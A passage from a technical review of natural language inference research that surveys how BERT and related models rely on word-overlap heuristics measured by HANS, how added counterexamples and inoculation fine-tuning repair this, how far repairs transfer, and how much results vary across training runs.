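Weak architectures can help find such examples. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained a bag-of-words model on MNLI and collected the 63,390 examples that it never learned or learned and then forgot. Among these, non-entailment pairs had more word overlap than entailment pairs, the reverse of the pattern in the full data. Training BERT a second time on these examples alone raised its HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on the same number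 of random examples gave a HANS accuracy of 63.6%.

### What size adds

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) compared ten pretrained models fine-tuned on MNLI alone. The figures are average accuracies in percent from their own training program.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 67 | 50 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 76 | 52 |
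| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 78 | 51 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80 | 52 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 87 | 78 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 88 | 78 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90 | 82 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84 | 69 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 86 | 71 |

Within the BERT family, larger models did no better on HANS up to BERT-medium, although their accuracy on MNLI rose by 13 points. HANS accuracy began to improve only with BERT-base. Parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, because ALBERT-base does as well as BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it does much more computation per parameter. More pretraining text also helps. RoBERTa-base, which has the same design as BERT-base but learned from about ten times as much text, matched BERT-large.

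Training code can affect scores as much as the choice of model does. The same model, BERT-base, scored 69% with Bhargava and colleagues' code and 54% with a widely used public version. Comparing models trained with the same code is therefore safer than comparing results across papers.

They also tested a design in which BERT encodes the premise and hypothesis separately and a small network compares the results. It reached 76.5% on MNLI but only 51.3% on HANS, and BERT-large did little better, so a pretrained encoder was not enough without added counterexamples. Encoding the sentences separately does not prevent a model from learning from counterexamples, however. InferSent also encodes them separately, and it learned the comparisons that Dasgupta and colleagues added to its training data.

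None of these comparisons includes state-space models, a newer design that carries a running summary of the text from one word to the next. These models encode word order, so DA's limit does not apply to them. But ESIM's results show that knowing a model encodes word order is not enough to predict what it would learn from MNLI.

### Building syntax into the model

One could supply grammar directly to a model that fails to use it. In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser*, Pang, Lin and Smith (2019) fed a trained parser's internal vectors into four NLI models, either at the final layer or where the model matches words. Their strongest model was MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on nine language tasks together. With the parser's vectors, its HANS score rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. It rejected 58% of the false overlap inferences instead of 53%, but still only 4% of the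 false subsequence inferences and 5% of the false constituent ones.

Pang and colleagues tested the other three models on HANS after training them on SciTail, a set of 27,000 pairs based on science questions. With the parser, DA's score rose from 50.1% to 53.4%. The parser's vectors depend on word order, which removes DA's formal limit, but DA still rejected only 20% of the false overlap inferences. ESIM's score stayed at about 52%, although it went from rejecting most of both the true and false inferences to accepting most of both.

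*HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer Across NLP Tasks* (Moradshahi, Palangi and colleagues, 2019) builds the distinction between a word and its grammatical role into the network. HUBERT adds a layer that rewrites BERT's vector for each word as the product of two vectors, one for content and one for role. The model selects them from 50 content vectors and 35 role vectors learned during training. Ideally, when "doctor" moves from subject to object, only its role vector would change.

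The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns cover HANS pairs labelled non-entailment.

| Model | Training data | HANS overall | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MNLI | 63.6 | 53 | 9 | 25 |
| HUBERT | MNLI | 52.3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| BERT | MNLI, then SNLI | 61.0 | 55 | 3 | 9 |
| HUBERT | MNLI, then SNLI | 63.2 | 70 | 4 | 11 |

Trained on MNLI alone, HUBERT followed the heuristics more closely than BERT. Moradshahi and colleagues suspect that HUBERT's extra parameters let it fit the patterns in MNLI more closely. Further training on SNLI raised its accuracy on the false overlap pairs from 8% to 70%. They take this as evidence that separate roles help a model transfer what it learns. But HUBERT's overall score after training on both datasets is no higher than BERT's after MNLI alone. The figures are also the best of at least three runs,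 and runs of the same model differ widely on this test.

Neither team added training examples chosen to contradict the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues did add such examples when training ESIM, and its accuracy on word-overlap pairs without entailment rose from 1% to 100%, even though ESIM had no parser and no separate role vectors. However, the added examples came from the same templates as the test.

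## Does the repair carry over to constructions and datasets outside the added examples?

A high score on HANS after training on its own templates does not show that the model learned anything useful elsewhere. Min and colleagues' inverted sentences also helped BERT with relative clauses, which is some evidence of wider learning. Other researchers have tested for transfer across constructions, text sources and tasks. Repairs usually carry over to new vocabulary, but less reliably to new sentence structures.

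### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Much of the evidence comes from a procedure that *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced to find out why a model fails a challenge set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith take a model trained on the original data and train it further on a small sample of the challenge set. They stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five epochs, then test the model on both the original test set and the challenge set. Min and colleagues mixed their new sentences into MNLI, whereas the further training in this procedure uses only the new examples, so the model can forget its original task.

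Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The model does well on both tests. They take this to mean that the original training data lacked examples of this kind and that the model can learn from them.
- Accuracy changes on neither test. They take this to mean that the model itself has a weakness, which exposure to the new examples does not fix.
- Accuracy falls on the original test, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets then conflict in some way, for instance in how often each label occurs or in which superficial cues predict it.

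They applied the procedure to ESIM and DA, both trained on MNLI, using five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues generated automatically in 2018.

| Stress test | What makes the pairs difficult | After inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | Gap closes, MNLI accuracy holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | Gap closes, MNLI accuracy holds |
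| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change on either test |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Little change on either test |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Gap closes, MNLI accuracy falls |

On the word overlap and negation tests, 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, were enough to close over 90% of the gap between ESIM's challenge accuracy and its MNLI accuracy. On the spelling test, even a version of ESIM that also takes each word's letters as input did not improve much. The length test is weaker evidence of a flaw in ESIM, because its accuracy there started only 2.5 points below its MNLI accuracy.

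### What the models had to learn

DA succeeds on the word overlap test even though it ignores word order, because the test does not depend on order. Every hypothesis ends in the same four words, which do not change the correct label, so DA can learn to disregard them wherever they appear.

The stress test also differs from HANS in the kind of error it detects. Despite its name, adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowers the hypothesis's overlap with the premise, as McCoy and colleagues point out. The stress test therefore detects models that reject a true inference because of some extra words, while the difficult half of HANS detects models that accept a false inference because all the words match, so passing one is no evidence of passing the other.

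ESIM closed the gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, and DA with 750. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and they found that three rules classify 82% of the 7,596 pairs correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
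3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

None of these rules compares two numbers. They also give wrong answers on ordinary text, which may explain why both models lost accuracy on MNLI. Liu and colleagues conclude that if a model masters a challenge set quickly but gets worse at its original task, the set probably covers only a narrow part of the phenomenon.

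The same doubt applies when MNLI accuracy does not drop, because a model could pass the challenge set by learning a cue that is specific to that set and does not reduce accuracy elsewhere.

### Learning the phenomenon or learning the dataset

Inoculation uses training and test examples from the same source, so a model that succeeds may have learned only the dataset, not the phenomenon. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Diversify Your Datasets* and built data to test it, varying one property at a time between training and test.

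They took premises from MNLI and turned each into a template with at least four open slots. Crowd workers wrote six fillers for each slot, and a program combined them into hundreds of premises with the same structure. The program then generated hypotheses that differed from the premise only in the phenomenon under study.

One phenomenon was the dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The sentence "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land" entails both that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy and that they have promised to lend some of their land. The program labelled "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy" a contradiction of that sentence. The other phenomenon was numerical comparison. If a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 years, it did not last less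 than 5, and it may or may not have lasted 8.

BERT-base trained on MNLI accepted 99.9% of the true dative inferences and rejected only 2% of the false ones, as a model relying on word overlap would. Further training on up to 4,000 dative examples raised its accuracy on the false inferences to about 90%, with similar accuracy on the true ones, but lowered its MNLI accuracy by about 2 points. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the original failure was mainly due to the training data.

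Rozen and colleagues then separated simple sentences (under 16 words, with the verb near the top of the parse tree) from complex ones (over 25 words, with the verb deeply embedded). BERT did well on simple sentences after training on either kind. On complex sentences, it did worse after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Replacing the verb with one absent from the training examples made little difference. Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned the alternation separately from the phrases' positions.

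The pattern was reversed for numbers. Changing sentence complexity lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points after 3,000 training examples, but changing the numbers lowered it far more. BERT trained on numbers from 30 to 49 scored below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples, and its accuracy had stopped rising. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it had mostly memorised which number is larger in particular pairs.

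BERT had seemed to master the task after about 10,000 examples when the training and test data covered the same wide range of numbers. Anyone following the original procedure would again have blamed MNLI, but the split by range points to a weakness in the model.

### Constructions left out of the training data

McCoy and colleagues' run without the swap template was one of five experiments on transfer between constructions. In each, they added pairs from 24 of the 30 HANS templates to MNLI and tested on the other six, so each template was left out of training once.

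BERT rejected an average of 56% of the withheld pairs across the 15 templates for false inferences, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone. Its accuracy on the 15 templates for true inferences fell from 98% to 73%, so mean accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%.

The averages hide large differences. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, first after MNLI alone and then after training with the template withheld.

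| Construction | True and false versions withheld | False inferences rejected | True inferences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | together | 25 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Relative clause | together | 18 → 84 | 99 → 100 |
| Adverb ("probably", "certainly") | together | 8 → 84 | 100 → 96 |
| Clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | together | 22 → 98 | 99 → 43 |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | together | 50 → 100 | 100 → 3 |
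| Main clause beside such a clause | together | 0 → 17 | 100 → 97 |
| Conjunction of two nouns | separately | 39 → 8 | 77 → 100 |
| Passive | separately | 0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

The most impressive generalization is to adverbs. With no adverb templates in the added data, BERT learned to reject the inference from "Probably the artists saw the authors" to "The artists saw the authors", while still accepting the inference from "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" to "The lawyers advised the manager". A general bias against answering "entailment" cannot explain both results. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other templates taught BERT not to apply the constituent heuristic indiscriminately, so it relied instead on what it had already learned about the adverbs.

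For clauses after "unless" or "because", BERT moved from accepting nearly every inference towards rejecting nearly every one, whether or not it was valid. It correctly rejected "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", but it also rejected "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which does follow. Results on the invalid inferences alone would therefore look like perfect transfer.

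The passive failed for a different reason. McCoy and colleagues withheld the true passive inferences but left the false ones in the training data, and BERT then rejected every true one. They think BERT may have learned that a passive premise always means "non-entailment". The conjunction results give this explanation some support. When only the true conjunction inferences from that group remained in training, BERT became worse at rejecting the false ones than it had been after training on MNLI alone.

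An augmentation set can therefore do harm if it shows a construction with only one label. Min and colleagues' inversion set has this flaw because it contains only non-entailments. But McCoy and colleagues trained only one model per experiment, and accuracy on individual HANS templates varies widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Comparatives and new sources of text

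McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT, trained on MNLI plus all 30 templates, on sentences from outside HANS, namely Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons. HANS contains no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Many of the comparisons are also implausible, such as one about a cat that is "not more nasty than the dog with glasses in a white dress".

The share of false inferences that BERT rejected rose from 28% to 73% on short comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT still accepted all the true inferences, as it had before. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length matters because most HANS sentences are short, an explanation consistent with the poor transfer from simple to complex datives. The gain also took 30,000 added pairs, so it does not show that a few hundred would be enough.

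Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between the two parts of PAWS, the scrambled Quora questions and the Wikipedia sentences, by training DIIN on QQP plus different sets of PAWS pairs. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent.

| Added to QQP | Quora PAWS test | Wikipedia PAWS test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| 11,988 Quora pairs | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| 49,401 Wikipedia pairs | 58.5 | 92.9 |
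| The same, plus 30,397 more word swaps from Wikipedia | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| Quora and Wikipedia pairs | 87.0 | 93.4 |

Without PAWS pairs, DIIN ranked the Wikipedia sentences little better than chance, which is about 44%. The Quora pairs gave it 52% of the improvement that Wikipedia's own pairs gave. On the Quora sentences, the Wikipedia pairs gave 57% of the improvement that Quora's own pairs gave, and 84% with the additional word swaps.

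Those extra swaps came from Wikipedia, so they brought the training text no closer to Quora in topic or style. Like the Quora test pairs, however, they consist entirely of word swaps, whereas the main Wikipedia part also includes back translations. How the pairs were made may therefore matter more for transfer than where the text came from, although the extra swaps also made the training set larger.

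### Fragments of logic

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, used grammars to generate eight datasets, which they call fragments, for phenomena beyond word order. Six cover negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. Two cover monotonicity, which determines whether a sentence stays true when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. For example, "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced".

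They adapted inoculation to protect the original task and called the result *lossless inoculation*. For each number of examples, from 50 to 3,000, they trained many versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the version with the highest average of its accuracies on the fragment and the original benchmark. Liu and colleagues had instead reported results for the learning rate that gave the best challenge accuracy, so some of the damage they observed might have been avoidable.

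| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity fragments | MNLI | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 83.7% | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | 72.0% | −5.9 |
| DA | 71.7% | 93.5% | 66.1% | −6.7 |

Before this training, BERT had scored 47.3% on the logic fragments and 62.8% on monotonicity. It could therefore learn either kind of reasoning, at least as the fragments present it, while losing little performance on its original task. DA did not master the comparatives, which depend on word order.

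The evidence on transfer is more limited. The logic test sets used names of people and places that never occurred in training. For monotonicity, Richardson and colleagues also replaced all the nouns and verbs with new ones, and BERT trained on the fragment still did well. Transfer to other sentence patterns is doubtful. Models trained only on a fragment scored below chance on ordinary NLI benchmarks and on a hand-written diagnostic set that covers many of the same logical phenomena. Models that had first learned MNLI might do better, but Richardson and colleagues leave open how far learning from narrow fragments generalizes.

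### Tables

Inoculation has been less successful when the premise is a table. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, 2021) used InfoTabS, a dataset of 23,738 pairs in which the premise is a fact box from Wikipedia. They edited hypotheses to change the label, for example by inserting "not" into the false statement that the album *Breakfast in America* was released towards the end of 1979. They also edited tables to contradict real-world facts, to check whether the model used the table or relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

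After further training on 100 edited hypotheses, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on label-changing edits rose from 51% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on the main test set fell from 75% to 67%. With 100 edited tables, the corresponding accuracies went from 44% to 50% and from 75% to 70%. Using 300 examples instead of 100 brought little or no further gain on the edited pairs.

Part of this loss may come from the choice of labels. The edited hypotheses included no neutral pairs, and accuracy fell by less than one point on a sample of original pairs without the neutral label. The choice of labels cannot explain the whole loss, because training on edited tables lowered accuracy by six points even on pairs that were not neutral.

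In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on one kind of edit carries over to other kinds on the same dataset. They started with RoBERTa-large trained on InfoTabS, trained it further on 500 examples of one kind of edit, and tested it on all five kinds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Further training on | Original test | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases |
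|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 57 | 47 | 67 | 70 | 67 |
| Typos | 75 | 59 | 44 | 64 | 66 | 68 |
| Negation | 67 | 53 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 62 |
| Numbers | 62 | 47 | 50 | 85 | 83 | 58 |
| Places | 56 | 47 | 54 | 85 | 86 | 54 |
| Paraphrases | 74 | 58 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 67 |

Training on numbers helped with places almost as much as training on places did, and vice versa. Both edits replace one detail with another of the same kind, such as "over 5 years" with "over 10 years". The model may have learned to check details against the table, or just to answer "contradiction" more often. The drop of 11 to 17 points on the original test suggests that answering "contradiction" more often explains at least part of the gain. Training on negation helped with negation and little else, and training on typos or paraphrases hardly helped even with edits of the same kind.

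### Reading comprehension

In reading comprehension, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. The challenge set Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage. For the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", the added sentence might be "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Models often answer "Chicago" because the added sentence's wording resembles the question's.

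Liu and colleagues found that 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for one such model, BiDAF, but they suspected it had only learned to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this by shuffling the sentences of each passage so the misleading one could appear anywhere. They used a small ELECTRA model, a relative of BERT, and compared 700 randomly chosen examples with the 500 on which the model's answers had varied most during training. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

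| Further training | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 42.4 |
| 700 random examples | 76.4 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 40.5 |
| 500 most variable examples | 75.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 39.6 |

With either selection, about half of the gain remained after the shuffling. The model had therefore learned something about misleading sentences in general, but much of its improvement depended on their position. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions from other sources, fell by 2.8 points, a larger drop than with random examples. This does not support Chen and Tanrikulu's claim that their selection method improves accuracy without loss of generalisation. They also describe no separate test portion of Adversarial SQuAD, so some of the gain may come from questions the model had already seen in training.

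### Does success on one test predict success on another?

Researchers often use a single challenge set as evidence of general robustness. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether this is justified. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on small samples of MNLI or SNLI. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on seven other datasets, including HANS and PAWS.

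Scores on any two tests may rise together just because the model is getting better at NLI. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each outside score from the model's accuracy on its own task and kept the difference:

residual = actual score on the outside test − score predicted from accuracy on the training task

They then calculated how strongly the residuals for two tests were correlated during training. A positive correlation would mean that when a model did unusually well on HANS, it also tended to do unusually well on PAWS. They found no general pattern, since the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models showed no stronger correlations. They added no counterexamples, so the study does not measure how far an augmentation set transfers. It shows that a higher HANS score is poor evidence of improvement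 on PAWS, even though both tests concern sentences with nearly the same words.

One response is to stop choosing the construction in advance. In *VAULT* (2025), a language model writes new hypotheses and the NLI model under repair classifies them. The system keeps the ones that the NLI model gets wrong, discards any whose label several language-model judges disagree on, and retrains the NLI model on the rest. *VAULT* reports gains at least 2% larger than those of earlier methods of this type on each benchmark. The examples are based on the model's own errors, so they are not limited to one template, but the system can find only errors that the generated hypotheses trigger.

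### When the repair carried over

Transfer was most reliable when only the words changed. BERT handled new dative verbs and new nouns and verbs in the monotonicity sentences, probably because it had learned during pretraining which words behave alike. Numbers were the exception, since knowing that 45 is more than 32 is not enough to determine whether 270 is more than 210.

The repair carried over to new constructions mainly when the training data contained many other constructions with both labels, as in the experiments that withheld HANS templates. It carried over poorly when the test sentences were longer or more complex than the training sentences, and augmentation could make performance worse when a similar construction appeared in training with only one label. When the added examples shared a cue, such as the position of a misleading sentence, part of the gain disappeared when that cue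 was absent. These results favour adding varied examples over adding many of one kind.

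## How many examples are needed, and how stable is the result from run to run?

Some researchers have repaired a model with 100 added examples, while others have only partly succeeded with more than 10,000. These counts are hard to compare because the researchers trained models on different things and measured success differently. Many of the results also come from only a few training runs, even though two copies of BERT trained on the same data can score 50 points apart on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS.

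### From a hundred examples to ten thousand

| Study and model | What the model had to learn | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ESIM | To disregard "and true is true" | 100 | Over 90% of the accuracy gap closed |
| Min and colleagues, BERT | To reject a sentence with subject and object swapped | 405 | 100% on the HANS swaps |
| Rozen and colleagues, BERT | Which dative sentences follow from which | up to 4,000 | About 90% of false inferences rejected |
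| Zhang and colleagues, BERT and DIIN | Which scrambled questions keep their meaning | 6,000 | Area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) of 74%, still rising |
| Rozen and colleagues, BERT | Which of two numbers is larger | about 10,000 | Apparent mastery, but only for numbers in the trained range |

Adding more inverted sentences helped little after the first 405. The first 101 raised BERT's mean accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs by 18 points, the next 304 by 25 points and the last 810 by only 2. One reason is that accuracy on the subject/object swap had already reached 100%. Another is that the last 810 had mixed effects on the other constructions. Accuracy on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions rose by another 6 to 12 points, but accuracy on passives fell by 16. Min and colleagues tested only three sizes, so 200 sentences might have been enough, and they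 suggest trying more sizes.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and DIIN on QQP plus increasing numbers of scrambled question pairs from PAWS. The AUC of both models rose from about 30%, close to chance, to 74% with 6,000 pairs. Doubling the number to 11,988 added 9 points for BERT and 4 for DIIN, and neither model's AUC had levelled off.

### Why the counts differ

An inverted sentence always has the same label, and the program always makes it in the same way. PAWS pairs come from swaps of many kinds of phrase, and the label depends on what moved. A model has to learn which swaps change the meaning, and even people sometimes disagree about that. Three of five annotators thought that asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music means something different from asking the reverse. The models that Tu and colleagues tested did much worse on PAWS than on HANS, even with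 equal numbers of training examples.

The number of examples needed also depends on how success is measured. A few examples can teach a model to answer "entailment" less often, which raises its accuracy on non-entailed pairs but would not change its AUC. Nobody has published an AUC for the models trained on inverted sentences. The closest substitute is d′, the measure of discrimination calculated earlier from the published means, which rose only from 1.17 to 1.35 on the overlap pairs. By a standard like the one for PAWS, even 1,215 inverted sentences were far from enough.

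### One hundred copies of BERT

All these counts depend on a model giving about the same result when it is trained again on the same data. McCoy, Min and Linzen tested this by fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, so only the random seed differed.

On MNLI, the 100 copies gave very similar answers. Two copies agreed on the label for 93.1% of the development pairs on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. On HANS, they differed widely. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the standard deviation (SD) measures how far a typical run is from the mean.

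| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| **HANS, correct answer non-entailment** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject/object swap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
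| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Depending on the run, a researcher who trained BERT only once could have concluded either that it cannot tell a subject from an object at all or that it does so better than chance. Results were stable mainly on examples the models almost always got wrong, such as passives, or almost always got right, such as most of the entailed pairs.

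McCoy, Min and Linzen think the results vary between runs because the loss surface has many local minima. The loss surface gives the training loss for every possible setting of the weights, and training moves downhill on it until it settles at a low point. If many low points are equally good on MNLI, the one the model reaches depends on the random seed. This fits the earlier calculation that a perfect grasp of structure in the complete-overlap pairs would lower the MNLI loss by only about 0.002, so training barely favors a model with that grasp over one without it.

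They propose two remedies, which are models with a stronger built-in preference for some generalizations and training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena. Augmentation is a small-scale version of the second. It seems to remove the variation between runs for the construction it teaches. With 405 inverted sentences, the mean on the swap template was 100% over 15 runs. Even allowing for rounding, no run can have scored below 92%, whereas the plain copies ranged from 0% to 66%.

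### Why HANS scores move together

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, studied more models and tests with fewer runs. They fine-tuned several models, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, ten times each on SNLI and MNLI together, and tested them on a range of challenge sets. BERT-base's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on the numerical reasoning stress test.

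Their figure for HANS is much smaller than the 12 points above because it covers all 30,000 items. The non-entailed overlap pairs are a sixth of HANS, so an SD of 12 points there contributes only about 2 points to the overall SD. An overall HANS score therefore looks fairly stable even when accuracy on the pairs that augmentation targets varies widely between runs.

To find the source of the instability, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong, with *N* items in the test. Then

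Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part is the variation each item would contribute if the model's answers were independent. The second is large when a run that gets one item right tends to get many others right. On HANS, the first part alone would give an SD of only 0.10 points, so nearly all of the 1.51-point SD comes from the second. By this measure, the 30,000 items are about as informative about differences between runs as 130 independent ones.

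The templates cause this. The correlations form clear blocks that match them, so a run tends to pass or fail a whole template at once. Adding items from the same template would therefore not make the score more reliable. Scores varied less on test sets based on natural sentences. Zhou and colleagues recommend more diverse vocabulary and syntax.

On an ordinary test set, much of the difference between runs can be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. Test accuracy had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.80 points, but the estimated SD of the models' underlying accuracy was 0.21. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set. On HANS, however, the correlated answers suggest that runs differ mostly because the models learned different things.

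Choosing a model by its MNLI score does not solve the problem, because MNLI and HANS scores were only weakly correlated during training. Zhou and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) using 80% of HANS and tested it on the remaining 20%. This raised BERT's mean from 61.6% to 64.3% but barely changed the standard deviation, which fell from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

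### Separate regions of the loss surface

If runs settle in different minima, the loss should rise somewhere between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such barriers between the same 100 copies of BERT. They mixed the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α running from 0 to 1

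They then measured the MNLI loss of each mixture. If the loss never rises above the straight line between the losses of the two models, the models lie in the same basin. For pairs separated by a barrier, they calculated the *convexity gap*, the largest such rise on any stretch of the path, and used it to sort the models into clusters.

The 100 models fell into two clusters. The 12 in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed overlap pairs and behaved as if they ignored word order, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The two clusters scored almost the same on MNLI, at 83.9% and 84.4%. The models in the larger cluster tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, so they had not simply learned the task. Juneja and colleagues conclude that they had learned enough syntax to follow a syntactic shortcut.

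The published means and SDs imply that the split between the clusters accounts for only about 30% of the variance in overlap accuracy, and the 88 models in the larger cluster still had an SD of 11 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore goes too far in describing sorting the models by overlap accuracy as essentially equivalent to sorting them by basin. The minima are also not fully isolated, since Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two groups along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant.

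Repeating the experiment with 100 models trained on QQP again produced two clusters, but their F-scores on PAWS were nearly the same, 43.6 and 42.4. Always answering "paraphrase" would score about 44, so neither cluster had learned to handle scrambled questions.

With longer training, QQP models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Longer training may therefore not help every run, but it can raise average accuracy. Min, Yang and Wein report that training BERT on MNLI for more than ten epochs significantly improved its HANS accuracy in all their settings.

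### Newer and larger models

The clear clusters may be specific to BERT, since Juneja and colleagues found none in RoBERTa, which also did better on the overlap pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more stable. The standard deviation on HANS was 1.78 points for BERT-large and 0.99 for RoBERTa-large.

HANS scores also vary more from run to run than ordinary test scores in models about a hundred times the size of BERT-large. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT three times on 128 SNLI examples. It scored 96.1 ± 0.1% on SNLI and 58.8 ± 5.6% on HANS. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 98.0 ± 0.1% on SNLI and 66.7 ± 2.7% on HANS. When they trained OLMo2 on 128 MNLI examples instead, even its MNLI accuracy varied by 12 points, so using such a small training set can itself add instability.

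Other recent work finds that results also vary from run to run well beyond HANS. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 3 to 4 points on several standard language tasks, and it found no seed that was consistently best. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that differences between training runs were about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds remain rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

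### What five runs can detect

A standard power calculation shows how large a difference Min and colleagues could detect with their five or 15 runs per set. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ runs with the same SD σ, the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is about

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With σ = 12 points, the SD of plain BERT on the non-entailed overlap pairs, this gives the following results.

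| Comparison | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 5 augmented runs with the 100 plain runs | 15 points |
| 5 runs with 5 runs | 21 points |
| 5 runs with 15 runs | 17 points |
| 15 runs with 15 runs | 12 points |

For five runs against five, a correction for the small samples raises the smallest detectable difference to about 24 points. The 45-point gain from 1,215 inverted sentences is far above all of these limits, and the 25-point step from 101 to 405 sentences is also above them. The 2-point step from 405 to 1,215 is far below them, and detecting a difference that small would take about 565 runs at each size. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per setting when the SD is 5 points. With the spread found on HANS, it would take about 90.

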